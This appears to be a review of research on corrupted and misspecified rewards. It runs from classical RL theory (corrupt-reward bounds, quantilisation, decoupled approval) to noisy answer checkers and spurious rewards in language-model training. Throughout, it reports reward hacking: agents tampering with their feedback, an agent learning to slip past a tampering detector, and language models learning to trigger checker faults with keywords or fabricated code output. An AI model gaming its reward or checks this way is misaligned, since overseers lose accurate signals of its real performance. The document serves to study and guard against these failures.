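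The narrow use helps the designer identify which part to repair, but a bad reward function is hard to distinguish from tampering with the input to a good one. Suppose a camera supplies a cleaning robot's reward and the robot covers the lens. The designer chose a bad reward function if it is a function of camera images, but if it is a function of dirt, the robot tampered with the input to a good one. Everitt and colleagues accept that what counts as tampering with a reward function depends on which part of the environment we regard as that function and on the conditions the designer intended, so we can't identify it from an ordinary MDP. They also treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

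The broad use seems better for deciding whether an agent's objective is misspecified, because the agent learns only from the observed reward. Whether the designer or the sensor is at fault is a separate question.

### What the observed rewards can't reveal

Could an agent, or an engineer reading its logs, discover the fault by studying the observed rewards? Without further assumptions, the answer is no.

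Suppose a robot can spend each step in the kitchen or in the shower, and the sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The sensor may be working, or it may be swapping 0 and 1.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 1 |
| True reward if the sensor works | 0 | 1 |
| True reward if the sensor swaps 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The observed reward matches the true reward if the sensor works, but ranks policies in exactly the wrong order if the sensor swaps the numbers. The robot receives the same data either way, so it behaves the same way. If it spends x of 100 steps in the shower, its true return (without discounting) is x with a working sensor and 100 − x with a swapping one. The best possible return is 100 in both cases, so its regret is 100 − x with the working sensor and x with the swapping one. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A robot that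 spends half its time in the shower has a regret of 50 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret any strategy can achieve.

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any number of states. It assumes that any true reward and any corruption function are possible. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any world A. Construct a world B with the same states and transitions by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r, and choose the corruption functions so that the observed rewards stay the same.
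2. The agent can't tell A from B, so it behaves identically in both.
3. At each step, its true rewards in A and B add up to 1. If its expected true return over t steps is G in A, it is t − G in B.
4. Let M be the highest expected true return that any policy can get in A, and m the lowest. The worst policy in A is the best in B, where it gets t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in A and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in B. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

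M − m is the largest regret any policy can have in A. If we choose A to maximize M − m, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

The theorem allows every conceivable fault, but nobody thinks a real sensor could have all of them, so much depends on which faults we assume are possible. One natural assumption is that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, in which case the earlier bound for small errors would apply. The paper rejects this assumption because the lagoon and the shower have very high observed rewards and a true reward of 0. The agent also can't average the errors away, as it could with random noise, because the shower gives the same wrong reading on every visit.

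### An agent that knows its rewards may be wrong

A more cautious agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. A Bayesian agent does this by assigning a probability to each possible world, updating the probabilities as it learns, and choosing the policy with the highest expected true return.

The paper assumes that this agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, that high rewards are common, and that the agent knows the maximum number of states with a faulty reward. Even with these advantages, its regret can be close to the maximum if at least two states may have faulty rewards.

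Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the agent knows that at most two of these rewards are wrong. After visiting every state, it settles in the one with the highest expected true reward according to its beliefs, say the state with observed reward 1. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state with observed reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two observed rewards are wrong, so the agent can't rule this world out. It makes the same observations there and settles in the same state, where it earns 0.1 per step instead of 1, so its regret stays at 0.9 per step. With n states the regret is 1 − 1/n per step, the same as for an agent that maximises observed reward.

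If an agent finds a reading of 1 suspiciously high and settles for 0.9 instead, the same argument applies against that choice. Revisiting a state doesn't help either, because it always gives the same reading.

This result concerns the worst world that the agent considers possible. If faults are rare and occur in random places, an agent with sensible beliefs will usually do well. But an agent that seeks high reward is drawn to faults that inflate the reward, as in the lagoon and the shower, so it reaches them more often than it would by chance.

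Choosing at random among several states with high readings gives some protection against faulty ones. This is called quantilisation, a term from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. In the ten-state example, an agent that picks one of the five states with the highest readings has an expected true reward of (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/5 = 0.62 per step in the bad world, so its expected regret is 0.38 instead of 0.9. If a fraction f of the states is faulty and the agent uses the best threshold for high readings, its regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². For f = 0.001, this is about 0.06.

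The experimenters tested the idea on small grids with one faulty tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. An ordinary Q-learning agent averaged about 0.92 in observed reward but 0.03 or less in true reward. The best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 with four good tiles but only 0.38 with one, and individual runs varied widely. The method depends on good options being much more common than faulty ones. Its basic form also requires the agent to visit every state before choosing, which is impractical in large environments.

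### Evidence from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets information about the shower's reward only while in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. The paper therefore considers what it calls decoupled reinforcement learning, in which agents can also learn about a state's reward from other states.

Suppose again that the sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, that true rewards can only be 0 or 1, and that at most one of the two rooms interferes with the sensor. An ordinary agent can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0 (if the shower is faulty) or 1 and 1 (if the kitchen is faulty). Now suppose the agent can ask about both rooms from either room, and each time the answers are 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Those must be the true rewards, because the answers could only be wrong if both rooms were faulty.

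The paper proves that an agent that can keep travelling between all the states can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe that state's reward from somewhere known to be safe, or
- it can observe the reward from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of faulty ones.

In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority is right. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to 0 over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward can be observed from only one place, so these conditions hold only if every state is safe or none is faulty.

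A supervisor could provide this evidence by carefully evaluating situations while the agent is safely in the lab. Stories could also provide it, since a story heard anywhere can describe a situation anywhere else. According to the paper, both sources could plausibly meet the conditions, but learning from a person's actions is less certain to, because actions mostly give information about states that are easy to reach. If a faulty state distorts what the agent sees the person do there, there may be no evidence from elsewhere to correct it.

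The conditions assume that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the evidence, rather than on which state the evidence is about. This assumption fits a wet sensor but not the boat race. CoastRunners gives points for the lagoon's targets wherever the agent is when it consults the scoring rules, so a hundred readings would all give the same wrong answer. The agent would need a different kind of source, such as a person who knows what a race is for. If that person had also misjudged the lagoon, taking the majority of their answers wouldn't help either.

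### Faults that stand out

Mancuso and colleagues avoid the need for outside evidence by assuming that the true reward changes gradually between nearby states, while faults appear as spikes. The designer specifies a distance between every two states, and the true rewards of those states may not differ by more than that distance. Their algorithm looks for the states whose observed rewards break this rule most often or by the largest amounts.

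The algorithm was tested on a grid of 25 squares where the true reward rises from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. Two corners have an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. One of these corners is next to a square worth 7, and the algorithm flags this corner as faulty because the reward jumps by 4 in a single step. It then replaces the corner's reward with the lowest value that the trusted squares allow, 7 − 1 = 6.

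An ordinary agent headed for a faulty corner and averaged a true return of 48. With the algorithm, the agent reached 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, though it needed nearly twice as many episodes. It also reached 64 on a second grid where the best route crossed faulty squares.

The assumption is strong. If the designer sets the distances too small, a genuine high reward in a single place looks like a fault.

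### When the agent can change the feedback

The 2017 model assumes that each state's reward is always faulty in the same way, and leaves open what happens if the agent can influence the fault. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can change any feedback they receive. A supervisor gives approval scores instead of rewards. These scores already account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

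Suppose one action presses a button that adds 5 to the score. If the supervisor scores the action the agent takes, pressing the button gets an extra 5 and the agent learns to press it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. If it presses the button, the extra 5 goes to whichever action it asked about.

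A policy gradient agent changes the probability of the action it chose in proportion to the score. The extra 5 is unrelated to that action, and the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1, so the average effect of the extra 5 is 0. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without the button.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its score by pushing a block.

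| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from rewards, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning from true rewards it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

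Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk over to the blocks, although it will tamper with them if they are on its way. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and the decoupled policy gradient agent tampered only as often as an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

The detector's failure shows the risk of relying on penalties. Uesato and colleagues found that it caught all tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each one slightly, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

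The proof requires the extra score to be the same for every action the agent asks about. It doesn't cover an action that raises only its own score, for example by persuading the supervisor that it is good. The approval scores in the experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were accurate from the start. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, and Uesato and colleagues leave open how to make such judgments accurate.

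## Answer checkers that make mistakes in language model training

Having a human approve every action is slow and expensive, so developers who train language models to solve mathematics or programming problems usually use a program to check the answers. The checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The true reward, r*, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the observed reward is the one the checker gives.

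The true and observed rewards often differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. When the auditor rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Language model checkers more often accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response containing only a colon.

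### Comparing answers to the same question

Training usually works by comparison. The model writes several answers to one question, and a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right.

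| Change to the rewards | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Add 5 | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Multiply by 10 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question's answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Adding a constant to every reward raises the average by the same amount, so the subtraction removes the constant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number scales the differences and the standard deviation equally, so the division removes the multiplier. Each answer gets its reward once, however long it is, so the constant can't favour long or short answers as it can in a task that the agent can end. The constant and the multiplier can differ between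 questions because GRPO only compares answers to the same question.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

A shift in reward that differs between answers to the same question doesn't cancel. Suppose all four answers are right, but a small length penalty makes their rewards 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The standard deviation is only 0.011, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of a few hundredths therefore pushes the model almost as hard as the one right answer did in the table.

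### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one.

A wrong answer gets a reward of 1 with probability ρ⁺ and otherwise 0, so its average observed reward is ρ⁺. A right answer gets 1 unless the checker wrongly rejects it, so its average is 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between the two is

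J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and a single formula covers both cases:

average observed reward = ρ⁺ + J × r*

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2). Wrong answers then earn an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8. The difference, J, is 0.7, so right answers still earn more. If ρ⁺ is 0.6 and ρ⁻ is 0.5, wrong answers average 0.6 and right answers 0.5, so J is −0.1 and wrong answers earn more.

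A policy that gets a fraction q of its answers right has an expected observed return of ρ⁺ + Jq per question. If J is positive, the observed reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, so it meets the ranking criterion and the best-policy criterion, however noisy the checker is. If J is 0, all policies tie. If J is negative, the ranking is reversed and the observed reward fails all three criteria.

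Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the gap is 2 with a perfect checker, about 1.41 with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and about −0.2 with error rates of 0.6 and 0.5. In their simplified model of training, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards 0 whenever J is positive, and the checker's errors only slow this down. The model must sometimes answer correctly, since otherwise training has no right answers to reinforce.

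### Correcting rewards with known error rates

This way of treating reward errors predates its use in language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes a faulty reward signal with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward appears as each possible observed reward. When there are two possible rewards, J is the determinant of this matrix.

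If the error rates are known, the agent can replace each observed reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J, which equals the true reward on average. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.

This works even for a checker that is worse than chance. With error rates of 0.6 and 0.5, an observed 1 becomes −4 and an observed 0 becomes 6, and the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers are again 1 and 0. But the correction increases the variance of the rewards, so the agent may need more samples. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of up to about 1/J² times as many, which is 2 times as many for J = 0.7 but 100 times as many for J = −0.1. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, because that theorem allows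 any fault, while here the agent knows or can estimate the error rates.

In GRPO, the same correction has no effect if J is positive, because it subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, and the advantage formula cancels both. Gupta and Joshi note that newer methods for language models therefore apply their corrections after computing the advantages.

Random errors can be more harmful when there are more than two possible rewards. Suppose an answer can deserve 0, 1 or 2 marks, and the checker randomly gives 1 mark to half of the answers that deserve 2. The average observed rewards are then 0, 1 and 1.5, which are still in the right order. But consider a policy whose answers deserve 2 marks with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 1.2 and its observed average is 0.9, so it ranks below a policy whose answers always deserve 1.

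In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) address this more general kind of error, including errors that change the best policy. They train a neural network to predict the distribution of observed rewards in each situation, then use its predictions to correct the rewards without knowing the error rates beforehand. In 44 of 48 tests, their methods had the highest return or came within 5% of it.

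### How much random error can training take?

Rad and colleagues tested the sign of J on Python programming problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
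|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely moved when J was 0 and collapsed when J was slightly negative. A length limit on answers may have contributed to the collapse. The training software gave a reward of 0 to answers that exceeded the limit, and a failing model tends to write longer answers. Rad and colleagues suggest that this added false negatives and lowered J further.

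The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives, but this probably depends on how often the model gets the question right. At 12.8%, the gap J/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because most answers are wrong and the false positives add noise to all of them. For a question that the model nearly always gets right, the formula gives a larger gap with only false positives.

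The runs also lasted only two passes through the training problems, so we can't tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. Often they wouldn't, because many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, and training settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. A smaller J weakens that push, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which combined a KL penalty with a fixed amount of training. When training is limited or includes a KL penalty, random errors can therefore fail the result criterion even though the ranking of policies is intact.

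Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated more reward errors in mathematics. They flipped rewards by question, so every right answer to an affected question got 0 and every wrong one got 1. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2. At 50%, training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, but J is 0 there, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were right.

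Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% with only 30% of questions flipped. J was 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. Qwen models can also improve on rewards unrelated to correctness, so their tolerance may be better evidence about these models than about noisy checkers in general.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on programming problems with GRPO. Flipping the rewards of a whole group turns 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1 and reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so it keeps the same sign for any p below 0.5. Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 with a clean checker. It lost less than 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, but much more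 from 40% upwards. These estimates are rough because the validation set had only 90 problems. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping single answers was worse than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 for single answers and 0.891 for whole groups, although only two runs support the lower figure. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought flipping single answers would only slow training.

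A likely explanation is how the checker's mistakes affect groups in which every answer is right. If the checker marks all eight answers in a group wrong, they all get a reward of 0, so their advantages are still 0 and the mistake does no harm. If it marks just one wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38. The model then learns to avoid a right answer, when the group should have had no effect on training.

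### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Unlike random errors, which a model can't cause, many real errors depend on what the answer contains, and a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check answers perfectly, and then added one fault at a time to the checker. The table shows each model's accuracy after training, measured with a perfect checker. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

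| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
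| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two faults differ only in the word that earns the reward, but the models used the two words differently. They opened their answers with "Certainly" and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Soon every answer contained "Certainly" and got a reward of 1, so all the advantages were 0 and the models stopped improving. When the word was "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

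To see why the second habit spreads, suppose a model writes 100 answers. Ten contain made-up code and are all wrong. The other 90 are worked out by hand, and 20 of those are right. The checker accepts only the ten answers with code and the 20 right ones. Its false-positive rate is 10 out of 80 wrong answers, or 0.125, and it never rejects a right answer, so J = 0.875, close to the 1 of a perfect checker. Training still favours code, because answers with code have an average reward of 1, while those worked out by hand have an average of 20/90 ≈ 0.22.

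If the checker instead made random errors at the same rate, answers with code would average 0.125 and answers by hand about 0.32, so training would favour working by hand.

The theory of random errors doesn't apply to this example, because it treats all wrong answers alike. The systematic fault rewards one kind of wrong answer every time, so the false-positive rate, which would stay constant if the errors were random, rises towards 1 as the model writes more answers of that kind. The theory would predict improvement throughout, because J stays positive as long as the checker rejects at least some wrong answers.

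Under the best-policy criterion, either word makes the observed reward misspecified, because a policy that always uses that word gets the highest possible reward whether its sums are right or wrong. The criterion gives the same result for a model that stops improving at 64% and one that ends at 0.6%.

### A word accepted half the time

Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a checker that accepted the word only some of the time. When the checker accepted it 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model at first behaved as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the fault, and training worked almost as well as with a perfect checker.

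This seems to be because a wrong answer containing "python" now earns only 0.5 on average, while a right answer still earns 1. A model that can learn to do the sums gains more by doing them than by writing "python", so the observed reward passes the best-policy criterion. It still fails the ranking criterion, because a policy that always writes "python" and is always wrong earns 0.5, more than one that gets 30% of its sums right without writing "python".

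Gupta and Joshi's explanation is instead that the feature's "conditional advantage" is too low. Egashira and colleagues use this term for the average advantage that answers containing the feature would have under a perfect checker. It measures whether such answers tend to be right, so it doesn't change when the faulty checker accepts the word less often.

Conditional advantage helps explain which features are dangerous. Egashira and colleagues took 51 three-word phrases that the untrained model used in 5% to 15% of its answers, and trained a model with each phrase as the accepted feature. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

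| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage were associated with correct work, so the model adopted them and then stopped improving. The other two were associated with wrong answers about equally strongly, but had opposite effects. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the model learned to do the sums.

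A checker's fault has no effect on training if the model never produces the output that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, using the same observed reward that ruined two other models. This model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well as with a perfect checker.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

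A checker that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse training. When the checker accepted wrong answers near the right one, accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept wrong answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer errors, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably teach the model to aim too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

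High error rates can also be fairly harmless. In another experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words, and it improved too. A model can escape a false negative by changing how it writes, but it still needs a right answer to get the reward, whereas an exploitable false positive lets it get the reward with a wrong one.

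The flips in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues did not depend on what the answers contained, so the models had nothing to exploit. This largely explains how a checker that makes mistakes can be "good enough" in some experiments while training collapses in others.

Plesner and colleagues also used two language models as checkers, with less reassuring results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of right answers, but a smaller share of the answers accepted by the small judge were right. We would expect this pattern if the model was exploiting the small judge, but we can't be sure with only one run per judge.

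Gupta and Joshi describe clearer cases. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a judge that tended to reward answers for their openings, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But a systematic fault does this kind of damage only if the model can exploit it. Lenient tests for simple programming problems raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems didn't change, and the share of answers wrongly accepted didn't grow over 800 steps.

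Some reported harm comes from checker errors that are neither random flips nor tied to an exploitable feature. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers from the model itself. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. When a question's key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is −ρ⁺. J is then negative for that question if the model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. The average J over all questions can still be well above zero.

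A developer who measures a checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers before training can therefore miss the errors that matter. Checking the model's answers during training, ideally with a slower and more accurate checker, is more informative. Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it on every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the accepted word and learned to do the sum correctly as well. Once every answer contained the word, the faulty checker gave them all a reward of 1 and their advantages were 0, so the model learned only from the perfect checker.

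## Random rewards that raised a mathematics score

Rad and colleagues' model barely improved when they trained it with a checker no better than a coin toss. By contrast, in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%.

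The table shows what happened when they rewarded the same model for other things.

| Which answers earn a reward of 1 | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Right answers | +29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Answers that match a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Answers chosen by a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the instructions ask | +13.8 |

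Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually gave gains similar to those from a probability of 0.5. But the results depended heavily on the model. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, while Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse.

A coin-flip reward gives every policy an expected observed return of 0.5 per question, whether it answers every question correctly or none. Every policy is therefore optimal under this reward, even one that is always wrong, so the reward fails the best-policy criterion. It also fails the ranking criterion, because it ties policies that differ in true return. It fails the result criterion because the same training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 78.5%, 7.7 points higher than random rewards did. This doesn't explain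 why random rewards improved the model at all.

### Why coin flips might help

Random rewards do not favour right answers on average, even when most of the rewarded answers are right, because GRPO compares answers with each other. If 12 of 16 answers are right, coin flips on average reward 6 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and leave the same numbers unrewarded. Training pushes the model towards the rewarded answers and away from the unrewarded ones, so the pushes towards and away from right answers cancel on average.

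Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The update rule favours whatever the model already tends to write | The gain disappears without that part of the rule |
| The model memorised the test questions before this training | The gain disappears on new questions |
| Random rewards do less damage to strong models | Stronger models gain more, even on new questions |

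### Clipping and made-up code

This part of the update rule, called clipping, discourages large changes. A language model writes text in small units called tokens. GRPO collects a batch of answers and then updates the model several times on that batch. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% above or below its value when the model wrote the answers, rewards stop pushing it further in that direction.

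When rewards are coin flips, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside this range. Above the range only downward pushes remain, and below it only upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 can easily leave its range of 0.016 to 0.024 on either side. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore only push this token up, after its probability falls below the range, so likely tokens tend to become more likely.

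Random rewards help only if the model's habits are already good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, because it had no way to run the code. Even so, it got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to 0.956 × 61% + 0.044 × 28% ≈ 60%, accounting for roughly half the gain.

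The habit of writing made-up code also ruined Egashira and colleagues' models when the checker accepted the word "python". But when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for that word alone, its score went up. They also raised its score by 15 points without any training, by making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

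Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off in three ways, and found no robust improvement. However, some runs without clipping reached high scores, and two of the three methods also reduced the number of updates to an eighth. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of the paper, but give clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the 2026 revision.

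Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on coin-flip rewards and found nearly the opposite. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time, and by their calculation the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. This doesn't show that clipping is unimportant, because the larger part mostly cancels over many coin flips, while a small correction in a constant direction adds up. The score gains without clipping are stronger evidence that the model doesn't need it to improve.

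### Memorised questions

MATH-500 is public, so Qwen models may have been trained on its questions and answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each question.

| Model and test | Reproduced the rest of the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
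| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer questions from LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |

It is hard to see how the model could do this without having seen the questions before. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which it couldn't have memorised. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

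Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest that memory contributed to the gains. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, besides being new, long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem from competition questions. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other, so the arithmetic test can't show that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500.

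Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse when they wrapped each question in the standard chat format. Much of the apparent improvement brought the model back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training that supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat a better prompt without training, such as one with a few worked examples.

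*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorised answers inside the Qwen model. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's score on the memorised questions by turning the activity of certain neurons up or down. This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, because they intervened on the mechanism rather than just observing it. But Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to present its answers better or to use abilities it already had.

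### Model strength and entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Some researchers had improved scores by training models to have lower entropy, which makes them more confident, so clipping might have helped by lowering entropy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve in both cases, so lower entropy can't be the general explanation for the gains.

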